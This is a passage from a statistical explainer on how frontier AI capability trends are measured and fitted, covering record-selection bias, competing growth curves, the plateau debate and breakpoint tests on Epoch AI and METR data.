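- *Best on release* keeps only the models that scored strictly higher than every earlier one. Epoch AI and METR had both used this by default before.
- *Named releases* keeps the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, and leaves out minor variants.
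- *Daily maximum* gives every calendar day the best score available on that day, so the series looks like a staircase.
- *Daily interpolated* draws a straight line from each record to the next and reads off a value for every day in between.

Suppose five models come out in a year. A, B, D and E are flagships, and C is a more expensive variant of B. D arrives a month after C and scores slightly lower.

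| Month | Release | Best on release | Named releases | Daily maximum | Daily interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A scores 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 3 | none | – | – | 130 | 131.5 |
| 6 | B scores 133 | 133 | 133 | 133 | 133 |
| 9 | C scores 140 | 140 | – | 140 | 140 |
| 10 | D scores 138 | – | 138 | 140 | 141 |
| 12 | E scores 143 | 143 | 143 | 143 | 143 |
| Fitted slope (points per year) | | 13.5 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 14.5 |

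The slopes come from least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals (the vertical distances between the points and the line). For dates *t* and scores *y*, with averages *t̄* and *ȳ*, the slope is

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum (t-\bar t)(y-\bar y)}{\sum (t-\bar t)^2}$$

For the four records, the average date is month 6.75 and the average score is 136.5. The least-squares slope is 88.5 / 78.75, or 1.12 points a month (13.5 a year).

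Named releases give a flatter line because they use D's 138 in month 10 instead of C's 140 in month 9. In the daily series, each day counts once, so a rise in the middle of the year affects the slope most because many days fall on each side of it. The interpolated slope is the steepest because the quick climb from B to C happens then. The daily maximum is flatter because E's score counts for only one day.

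The spread is similar in real data. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and a line through their scores rises by 14.2 points a year. Turning the same scores into a daily maximum gives 14.7, and interpolating between them gives 13.9. Choosing named releases requires some judgement. One reasonable list has 18 flagship reasoning models from o1 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, without mini, Flash, Codex or OpenAI's Pro versions. Its slope is about 13, which is lower mainly because OpenAI's Pro versions set five of the 13 records. Epoch AI reports that its main conclusions held under all four preparations.

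The analyst also has to choose which models count toward the record. Epoch AI keeps separate frontiers for reasoning and non-reasoning models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 set a non-reasoning record of 137.6 in February 2025, when the reasoning model o1 had already reached 142.7.

### Why the best of several noisy scores is too high

A model whose measured score happens to be too high is more likely to set a record than an equally good model whose score is too low. Record-holders' scores therefore tend to overstate their ability, even if scores across all models are right on average. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, study a related problem, the winner's curse, in which a developer tries many prompts on one benchmark and the winning prompt's score may not match its performance on fresh data.

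The size of the bias is easy to work out for two models of equal ability. The larger of two numbers *x* and *y* is their average plus half the distance between them:

$$\max(x,y) = \frac{x+y}{2} + \frac{|x-y|}{2}$$

If the two errors are independent and normally distributed (the usual bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, the average distance between them is 2/√π, or about 1.13. Half of that is 0.56, so the better score is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high. For *n* models, the expected excess is

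$$E_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where *φ* is the height of the bell curve at *x* and *Φ* is the share of the curve below *x*. This gives 1.16 standard deviations for 5 models and 1.54 for 10. The excess grows ever more slowly, and 20 models reach only 1.87.

If ten models with the same true score of 150 came out one after another, and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected record would be 151.1 after two releases, 152.3 after five and 153.1 after ten. The record would rise by about three points even though the models had not improved.

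### What more frequent releases do to the slope

The bias steepens the slope of the frontier series only if it grows, because a constant bias raises every point by the same amount. Suppose that ability rises by exactly 10 points a year and that all the models of a given year are equally good. If two models come out in the first year, five in the second and ten in the third, and the error is 2 points as before, the best score rises on average by 11.2 points and then by 10.8. If ten models then come out every year, the average gain returns to 10 points.

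Releases have become much more frequent. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counts one frontier model from the major developers every 38 days in 2023 and one every 8 days in 2026, or about 10 a year and 46 a year. If all the models in each year had been equally good, the expected gap between the highest score and the average would have grown by about 0.7 standard deviations.

The daily maximum has a second problem, even if every score is exact. It stays flat between releases while ability keeps rising, so it lags behind. Suppose ability rises steadily by 12 points a year, with a release every six months in the first year and every month in the second. The daily maximum is then on average 3 points too low in the first year and half a point too low in the second, so its yearly average rises by 14.5 points instead of 12.

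### The size of the bias in published data

For the last four record-holders in Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the 90% interval extends about 3 points on either side of the score, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 if the distribution is normal. The 12 increases from one record to the next average 2.2 points, and four are smaller than 1.2.

If the errors in two successive record-holders' scores are independent, the error in the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.8 × √2, or about 2.6. With a lead of 2.2 points, the probability that the newer model is really better is then about 80%, if nothing else is known about the two. Claude Fable 5 leads the previous record-holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, by only 0.8 points (162.5 to 161.7), which gives a probability of about 60%. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, from Epoch AI's data, that the lead changed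 hands 17 times after February 2024 and that a model typically stayed on top for about seven weeks, though some of those changes were probably due to chance.

The effect on the long trend is much smaller. With a standard deviation of 1.8 points, Segreto's release counts imply that the bias grew by a little over one point. Going from one clear leader to five equally good rivals would add about two points. The index rose by 36 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so this bias explains at most a small part of the rise. The bias matters more in comparisons between consecutive half-years, because each contains only a few records.

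#### Correlated errors

These calculations unrealistically assume that the models' errors are independent. Epoch AI notes that the estimates of ability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated. If the index overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, for example, it also overestimates the ability of all the best models. A shared error of this kind cannot change the order of those models.

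If *σ* is the standard deviation of each model's error and *ρ* the correlation between the errors of two models, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

For illustration, a correlation of 0.8 would reduce the figure from 2.6 to about 1.15, and a 2.2-point lead would then have about a 97% probability of being real. The bias from picking the best model would also shrink to 45% of its former size, because only the independent part of the errors affects which model scores highest.

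Shared errors can change the slope of the whole trend, and adding more models does not average them out. For example, the overestimated task times that METR (2026) describes inflate the horizons of all the best models at once. Lowering those horizons by 30%, roughly METR's estimate, would remove about half a doubling. Older models, whose horizons are far below the longest tasks, would change much less, so the trend would flatten while the ranking stayed nearly the same.

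Epoch AI refits the trend on each of 500 resampled versions of the index so that the uncertainty of its slope reflects shared errors. The refits do not remove the bias, because the central line is still fitted to the record-holders' published scores.

### Variants, previews and unreleased models

When several models come out on the same day, Epoch AI counts only the one with the highest score. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day in April 2026, and only the Pro version, which scored 161.71, counts. GPT-5.5 scored 158.67, just above the old record of 158.55. The same thing happened with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Counting the three standard models would add three nearly meaningless records to the series, each set by less than 0.3 points. However, counting only the best model of the day favours developers that release many variants at once. The highest-scoring model is also not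 always the largest. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the small o1-mini scored 136.6 and o1-preview 135.8, a difference well within the error.

Epoch AI treats a preview and the final version as different models if they have different dates. OpenAI's o1 therefore set a new record three months after o1-mini, with a gain of 6 points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has three entries, with scores of 144.6 in March 2025, 143.0 in May and 145.8 in June. The March version set a record, but the higher-scoring June version did not, because o3 had reached 147.1 in April. Counting only final versions would therefore remove Gemini 2.5 Pro from the frontier. Dates can also be uncertain, as an earlier Epoch AI table dates the March version to 9 April, nine days later than the current table does.

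That earlier table also includes models that their developers described but never released. Two of them, Google's GLaM and Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG, had the highest scores in the winter of 2021–22, before GPT-3.5. They belong in a history of what developers could build, but not in a history of what the public could use. Mixing the two makes the dates inconsistent, because a developer may announce one model months before its release and another on the day of release. The current index avoids most of this problem by starting in 2023.

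METR publishes an estimate for a model once the model is public and METR trusts the result. It warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which selected partners had been using before its public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's September table does not include the model, so the two organisations' frontiers contain different models for the same months.

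Many models also let the user set how much effort goes into an answer. Epoch AI keeps only the highest score across these settings, so one of its tables gives Claude Opus 4.7 the same index value, 156.3, with thinking switched off and at high effort. This repeats the bias of the maximum within a single model. If five settings were equally good and each run had a standard error of 2 points, the highest score would be 2.3 points too high on average. Models tested at more settings therefore gain an advantage. Treating every setting as a separate model would avoid this, but it would add candidates for each frontier record.

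### What interpolation and named releases lose

Interpolation removes the lag of the daily maximum and stops months with many releases from counting for more than months with few. The change in weighting is largest for GPT-4, which led the index for about a year. That year is one of nine gaps in the best-on-release series of non-reasoning models, but almost half of the days in a daily series. The slope therefore falls from 6.4 points a year to 5.7 with interpolation and 5.2 with the daily maximum.

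The interpolated line still passes through every record, including the lucky ones, so it doesn't correct the bias of the maximum. Each interpolated value also depends on the next record, so nobody could have known it at the time. Interpolation turns a sudden jump into a gradual climb, which can hide a structural break or a cycle. The 636 daily values come from only 13 measurements, so the usual formula for the uncertainty of a slope would give a figure that is far too small.

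Selecting models by name deals with the bias more directly. A lucky score does not help a model enter the series, so good and bad luck roughly cancel out in the fit, although developers may still choose which version to release, or what to call it, after seeing its scores. The series also includes models that fall just short of the record. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 in July 2026, less than a point below Claude Fable 5. That score is good evidence of where the frontier was that summer, but the best-on-release series leaves it out.

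The drawback of a named series is that it tracks the typical flagship, which can score well below the best model. Claude Opus 4 scored 143.0 in May 2025, four points below o3, which was already available. A list limited to three companies would also miss a record set by any other company. The names also change. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, with scores of 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2, and an analyst has to decide whether one of them is the flagship or all three are.

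## The shape of the trend: straight line, acceleration or plateau

Forecasting from a frontier series requires fitting a curve to its data points. On Epoch AI's index, a straight line means that the best models gain the same number of points every year. On METR's chart, which uses the logarithm of the time horizon, it means a constant doubling time. Other curves bend upwards as progress speeds up, or level off. Changing the scale can straighten or bend any of these curves, so each comparison below uses one scale.

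### Eight curves through three points

Suppose the record on some index is 0 at the start, 10 after one year and 24 after two. The table shows eight common curves, fitted to these points and then extended. Here *t* is the time in years, and the other letters are constants the analyst adjusts to fit the curve.

| Curve | Formula | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | 35 | 47 | 71 |
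| Logistic | *a* + *L* / (1 + e<sup>−*k*(*t*−*m*)</sup>) | 41 | 58 | 82 |
| Gompertz | *a* + *L* exp(−e<sup>−*k*(*t*−*m*)</sup>) | 40 | 56 | 83 |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | 40 | 56 | 91 |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)<sup>*p*</sup> | 40 | 58 | 96 |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | 42 | 64 | 120 |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e<sup>*ct*</sup> | 44 | 71 | 163 |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b* / (*t*₀ − *t*) | 45 | 80 | 360 |

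The straight line comes within 1.3 of each of the three data points, and the other curves pass through all of them. One year ahead, the seven curves' forecasts are within about five points of each other, but four years ahead the highest is more than four times the lowest.

Under the quadratic, the yearly gain grows by a fixed amount (10, 14, 18...), and under the exponential it grows by a fixed percentage, here 40%. The log-augmented line also speeds up, but its acceleration shrinks over time. The power law speeds up if *p* is above 1. Here *p* is 1.26 and *t*₀ is zero, so the total grows 2.4-fold each time the elapsed time doubles. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date, *t*₀, here year 7. No real score can do that, so a hyperbolic trend has to break before then.

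The logistic and Gompertz curves are S-shaped and level off at a ceiling. A logistic curve climbs fastest halfway up, while a Gompertz curve climbs fastest 37% of the way up and then approaches its ceiling slowly. Each has four adjustable constants, so three points cannot determine it. The table therefore assumes that both climb fastest in year 3. This gives a ceiling of 97 for the logistic curve and 123 for the Gompertz curve, although the two are almost identical for the first four years.

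### The price of extra constants

A curve with more constants can follow the data more closely, including the noise. Two standard scores, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), charge a price for each constant:

$$\text{AIC} = n \ln\frac{RSS}{n} + 2k, \qquad \text{BIC} = n \ln\frac{RSS}{n} + k \ln n$$

Here *n* is the number of points, *k* the number of constants and *RSS* the sum of the squared residuals. A lower score is better. Suppose a straight line through 20 points leaves an *RSS* of 80 and a quadratic leaves 71. The quadratic's better fit lowers the first term by 2.4. AIC adds 2 for the extra constant, so the quadratic scores 0.4 lower. BIC adds ln 20, or 3.0, so the line scores 0.6 lower. Analysts usually treat gaps of less than about 2 as a tie.

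Krakauer used AIC to compare how well three curves fit the best score to date on each of five well-known benchmarks. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks, and MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems. The table shows how far each curve's AIC is above the lowest for that benchmark, so the best curve has a value of 0.

| Benchmark | Points | Line | Logistic | Gompertz | Winner's fitted ceiling |
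|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 94% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | none |
| MATH | 9 | 0 | 7.5 | 8.8 | none |
| HumanEval | 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 12.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 92% |

Only two of the five results are clear. On MATH, the straight line beats both S-curves by more than 7, and on GPQA Diamond, both S-curves beat the line by about 13. The logistic and Gompertz fits are too similar on every benchmark to show which is better. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so HumanEval's fitted ceiling of 104% is impossible, and the straight-line trends on GSM8K and MATH cannot continue indefinitely.

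Even the two clear results depend on which formula is used. AIC is too lenient towards complicated curves when there are few points. The usual correction adds 2*k*(*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1), where *n* is the number of points and *k* is the number of constants, including one for the size of the noise. For GPQA Diamond it adds 30 to the logistic's score and 6 to the line's, which reverses the result. With the correction, the straight line gets the better score on all five tests. This is weak evidence that scores rise in straight lines, because seven to ten records are too few to support a curve with four constants.

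#### Why levelling off on one test says little

Percentage scores have to level off near the test's maximum, and sooner if the answer key has errors, even if the models' ability keeps rising steadily. A plateau on one test therefore does not show that ability has stopped growing.

Scores on one test also don't predict scores on another. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone looking at a chart of speech-recognition scores in 2013. That person might have guessed the 2015 speech scores correctly, but could not have known that reading comprehension scores would rise quickly after 2016. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which has no built-in maximum, partly because of the limits of percentage scores. If successive models made no progress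 on a new, hard test, that would be much better evidence of a plateau than flat scores on an old test near its maximum.

### Testing curves on later data

AIC and BIC score a curve on the data used to fit it, but a forecaster cares more about how well it predicts new data. Expanding-window cross-validation imitates forecasting. The analyst fits the curve to the early part of the series, predicts what came next, measures the error, adds the next observation to the fitting data and repeats.

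Suppose the scores for years 3 and 4 in the invented series are 41 and 58. Fitted to the first three points, the line predicts 35.3 for year 3 and the quadratic predicts 42. After the analyst adds year 3 and refits both, the line predicts 53 for year 4 and the quadratic predicts 61.8. The root-mean-square error is 5.3 for the line and 2.7 for the quadratic, so the quadratic forecasts better, although it overshot both times.

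#### Epoch AI's comparison

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran this kind of test on four measures of ability:

- the ECI, with a result for GPT-3.5 added so that the series starts in March 2022;
- the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- a combined mathematics index, which applies item response theory to the individual questions of MATH's hardest level, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, with further results from the testing site MathArena;
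- an index built in a similar way from WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure by least squares. Six were a straight line, a log-augmented line, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, and all but the straight line could bend only upwards. The other two were made of straight pieces. The *reasoning split* fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, so both the level and the slope can differ. The other uses either one line or a line with a single kink, whichever has the lower BIC. The METR series is already in logarithms, so a straight line there means exponential growth in minutes, and an exponential means that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Epoch AI left out the logistic and Gompertz curves, so its test could find acceleration or steady growth but not a plateau.

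The first window closed in January 2024 for METR's series, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML, so each curve had at least four or five points to start from. Epoch AI measured the forecast error over several periods, from the next record to everything within 12 months, but decided in advance that the six-month error would count most. A longer period would have left too few windows, and a shorter one would barely have tested the forecast.

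Epoch AI also checked whether the top-ranked curve for each series stayed first when some of the data was removed. It dropped one observation at a time, or one block of 10% of the days in the daily series, and compared the curves again. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined a set of best-performing curves. In a series of 20 records or fewer, one such trial is enough. Epoch AI describes this as a rough guide to which curves are close, not a formal test.

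Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. The two slopes of the ECI records, 14.2 and 6.4 points a year, are consistent with that ratio. A single straight line gave the best forecasts on WeirdML V2.

The reasoning split won partly because of hindsight. Epoch AI divided the models in 2026, after it was clear that the first reasoning models had mattered. Data that end before September 2024 include no reasoning models, so they can't be used to fit a trend line for them. The "reasoning" label also covers several changes that arrived within a few months of one another, including more computation per answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

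For any one measure, several upward-bending curves forecast nearly as well as two straight lines, which is why Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate. Two straight lines imply that the pace changed once, while a quadratic or an exponential implies that it keeps rising. There is good evidence that progress since 2023 has been faster than a single straight line would predict, but much less evidence about whether it is still speeding up.

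WeirdML V2 may be an exception because it gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Alternatively, a real change could have gone undetected because the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on both fields, and computers can check the answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

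Later results give this caution some support. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show how well models do such work, but not how fast they are improving at it.

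#### How far apart the forecasts lie

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* carries the comparison further into the future and includes a curve with a ceiling. This reanalysis estimates the difficulty of METR's tasks, the ability of the models and the curve of ability over time all at once. The straight line, the quadratic, the power law and the saturating curve predicted held-out results about equally well. The dates at which they reach a given 50% horizon are far apart:

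| Curve for the logarithm of the horizon | One month of human work | 125 years of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
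| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The ranges are 95% intervals, and each assumes that its curve is the right one. The choice of curve moves the 125-year date by two and a half years, and under the saturating curve there is no such date. The reanalysis also tried a hyperbola, but the estimated date at which it reaches infinity stayed where the analyst's starting assumptions had put it, so the data held no information about that date.

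The main comparison uses only METR's newer data, which start around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A METR researcher objected that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that most of the curves would not fit the early years well. When the author added the older models, the curves still fit about equally well, but the longer series had a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed closely.

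### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani's preprint *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (9 February 2026) makes the best-known argument that the time horizon is about to level off. It uses the 15 record-setting models in METR's data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025.

METR rejected a logistic curve because its inflection point would lie far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the horizons in minutes and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, already in the past. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

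That comparison favours the logistic because it has three constants, one more than the exponential, and because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising the error in minutes, whereas METR minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon. An error measured in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. Across 15 models, missing GPT-5's horizon by 30 minutes adds 60 to the mean squared error, while predicting zero for GPT-4, whose horizon is four minutes, adds about 1.

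METR objects to S-curves for a different reason. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the fitted ceiling. Well before the inflection, doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection one doubling time later leaves the curve almost unchanged. Only data from the period when growth is already slowing can determine the ceiling, so the estimate by Ge and colleagues depends on a handful of models from 2025.

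Their explanation for the plateau is that ability is a product of separate technologies. One is the base model, which improves with more data and greater size, and the other is reasoning:

$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(d) \, \left(1 + \gamma_2 \, r(d)\right)$$

Here *h* is the horizon, *d* the release date, *b* the base ability and *r* the reasoning ability, which is zero for models without it. The two γs set how much each part contributes. Multiplying the two parts is plausible because reasoning is useless without a good base model and makes a good one much better. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this assumption properly.

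Ge and colleagues also assume that each technology follows a logistic curve. Fitted to METR's data, their equation puts the inflection of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. The logistic version had an error of 204, compared with 512 for a version using a flexible spline and 2,875 for one in which both parts grew exponentially. These figures are weak evidence. The exponential version contains METR's curve as a special case, with γ₂ close to zero, yet its error is eight times that of METR's curve. The gap must come from the method of fitting, because they fitted their versions to successes and failures on individual tasks and then measured the errors in minutes.

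A theorem connects these assumptions to the plateau. In simplified form, Ge and colleagues consider *k* technologies that take off one after another, α units of time apart:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha)$$

They prove that *f* grows exponentially before the first inflection, grows at a falling rate between inflections, and stays between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum after the last one. Each technology adds to the growth rate the fraction of its ceiling that it has yet to reach, so with three technologies the rate falls from about 3 to 2, then to 1 and finally to 0.

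Growth in this simplified version can therefore only slow down, so its curve would bend downwards throughout on METR's logarithmic chart, whereas Epoch AI found that the real series had bent upwards. The fitted equation avoids this problem because its reasoning term starts from 1 instead of zero and can add a burst of growth. The theorem thus supports the eventual plateau better than it explains the earlier years.

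The conclusion also assumes that no new technology will follow those on the list. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, saying that progress will stop without another breakthrough as large as reasoning and that the data cannot show whether one is coming. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts the slogan that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but points out that the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology. Both sides agree that S-curves can follow one another but disagree about when the last one arrives.

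Ge and colleagues present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. They note that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their own curves have more constants than METR's. In the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, *Position* has the bolder subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", although its abstract still disclaims any rigorous forecast.

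### What METR measured afterwards

The preprint does not give the height of the plateau, but it can be worked out from the simple logistic, whose ceiling is twice its value at the inflection. Among METR's results at the time, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The curve must have been at about 100 minutes at its inflection in early June, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

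METR had already measured a model above that level. It added Claude Opus 4.5 to its public page on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint, and now estimates that model's horizon at 293 minutes. It added GPT-5.2 on 4 February, with a horizon of about six hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 later that month, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

METR's switch to a larger set of tasks explains part of the difference. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives it as three hours. Raising the ceiling in proportion brings it to about 4 hours 20 minutes, which all three newer models still exceed. Lee's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, is also entirely above that ceiling.

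Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the ceiling by a wider margin. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so the exact figure is unreliable, but even the lower end of the interval is about twice the adjusted ceiling.

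Errors in the human times would not make the logistic more plausible. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the logistic's ceiling would move with them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which did not test for one possible bias, that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people.

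METR's original exponential, with a doubling time of seven months, also underestimated the spring results. Starting from GPT-5's three-hour time horizon in August 2025, it gives six hours for March 2026, below the whole interval for Claude Mythos Preview. The 131-day doubling time that METR estimated from models released since 2023 gives a little over nine hours, just inside the interval. The spring results therefore count against both the plateau and the slower exponential that Ge and colleagues compared it with.

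Their two-part equation is harder to refute, because it stays close to METR's old exponential until about 3 July 2026 before levelling off, and because its ceiling is higher. The old exponential, extended from GPT-5's original 2 hours 17 minutes, reaches about six hours in June 2026. Reasoning would then be at half its final strength, so the horizon could at most roughly double, to 12 or 13 hours, or to 16 or 17 after adjusting for the newer tasks. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview reached about that level in March, but the lower end of its interval was below it.

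Evidence from after July does not show a plateau either. METR published its update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially. Anthropic's scores have also risen faster since October 2025, though according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, that series includes three internal models stronger than any public one.

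Growth could still slow without reaching a plateau. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, when that training will take up a sizeable share of spending on computation and developers will no longer be able to expand it much faster than their whole budget. METR's chart would then show a straight line with a gentler slope. Anthropic's scores had not slowed in this way by October 2026, but they cover only one developer.

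## The faster pace since 2024 and how it was tested

Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison favoured separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, but the analysts chose that split with hindsight. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI had used a computer search to find when the pace changed, and found that the frontier of the ECI had been improving almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before.

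### A search over 5,000 dates

The public index starts in 2023, which leaves little history before a break in 2024. Epoch AI therefore extended it back to December 2021 and accepted older models with three benchmark scores instead of four. The extension barely changed the ranking; Claude 3 Haiku moved the most, from 97th to 102nd. The data ran to December 2025 and covered 149 models, 17 of which set a record on release.

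Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the 17 records and required them to meet at a date *τ*:

$$y = a + bt + c\max(0,\ t-\tau)$$

The last term is zero before *τ*, so the slope is *b* before that date and *b* + *c* after it. For any fixed *τ*, ordinary least squares estimates the other three constants. Epoch AI tried 5,000 values of *τ* between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, or 1.85 times as steep.

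A single straight line through the same records rises by 10.9 points a year and leaves a residual sum of squares of 237. The bent line reduces that to 138, but it has four constants instead of two. With the AIC formula from the previous section, the two scores are

$$17\ln\frac{237}{17} + 4 = 48.8, \qquad 17\ln\frac{138}{17} + 8 = 43.6$$

BIC also favours the bent line, by 47.0 to 50.4 (lower is better). Epoch AI calculates an evidence ratio of 13.5 from the AIC gap and a Bayes factor of 5.7 from the BIC gap, both in favour of a break.

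To see how uncertain these numbers are, Epoch AI resampled the dataset with replacement, rebuilt the frontier and refitted the lines each time. The 90% range is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the date of the break. The data therefore support a faster pace much more strongly than any particular month for the break.

The slower of the two lines is based on only six models, four of which came out within 14 weeks in the winter of 2021–22. Their scores are also the least certain in the series. The 90% interval for Megatron-Turing NLG runs from 94 to 127, which is wider than the rise from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI warns against drawing strong conclusions from single values from before 2023, although it reports that its findings change little without those models.

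### Why a searched-for date looks too certain

Suppose that Epoch AI had named 8 April 2024 in advance, for some reason unconnected with the scores. The usual test would then compare the improvement in fit with the scatter that remains:

$$F = \frac{RSS_1 - RSS_2}{RSS_2/(n-3)} = \frac{237-138}{138/14} \approx 10.0$$

Random noise around a straight line would produce a value above 4.6 only 5% of the time, and a value as high as 10.0 about once in 150 tries.

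But the computer picked that date because it gave the best fit out of 5,000. Any noisy series has some stretch where the points bend upwards by chance, and a search will find it. The sup-F test, a standard tool in econometrics, accounts for this. The analyst calculates *F* for every candidate date, takes the largest value (the supremum) and compares it with the largest values that the same search finds in series with no break.

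That raises the 5% threshold for the 17 dates in Epoch AI's series from 4.6 to about 9.3, according to a standard approximation that assumes independent noise of equal size. A value of 10.0 still passes, but noise alone would produce one that high about once in 25 tries. AIC and BIC do not solve the problem, because they penalize the break date as if it were an ordinary constant. Under the same assumptions, AIC would select a bent line in up to a third of series that have no break, and BIC in about a sixth.

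Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples from its 17 records. The bent line beat the straight one on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%, so the result does not depend on one or two models. This test cannot show how often noise alone would produce such a bend, because every sample comes from records that already contain it.

With so few records, the test can also miss real breaks. The records scatter around the bent line by about 3 points. If the true slopes were the ones Epoch AI estimated, a sup-F test on 17 such records would detect the change only a little more than half the time. If the pace had risen from 8.3 to about 12 points a year, it would detect the change about one time in eight. Finding no break in a series this short is therefore weak evidence of a steady trend, including on WeirdML V2.

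The assumption of independent, equal noise is also too generous. Neighbouring records share errors, which push several consecutive points to the same side of a line, and in a search this pattern is easily mistaken for a change of slope. The chance of a false alarm is probably higher than one in 25, though nobody has published a figure for this series.

#### False alarms on invented data

Ho and colleagues used simulation to measure the false alarms of a similar detector. They simulated scores for invented models, whose ability rose linearly and then sped up, on invented benchmarks of steadily rising difficulty. They then fitted their index to these scores, searched for one breakpoint in the frontier, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

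When the pace really doubled, the detector usually found the change within two or three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

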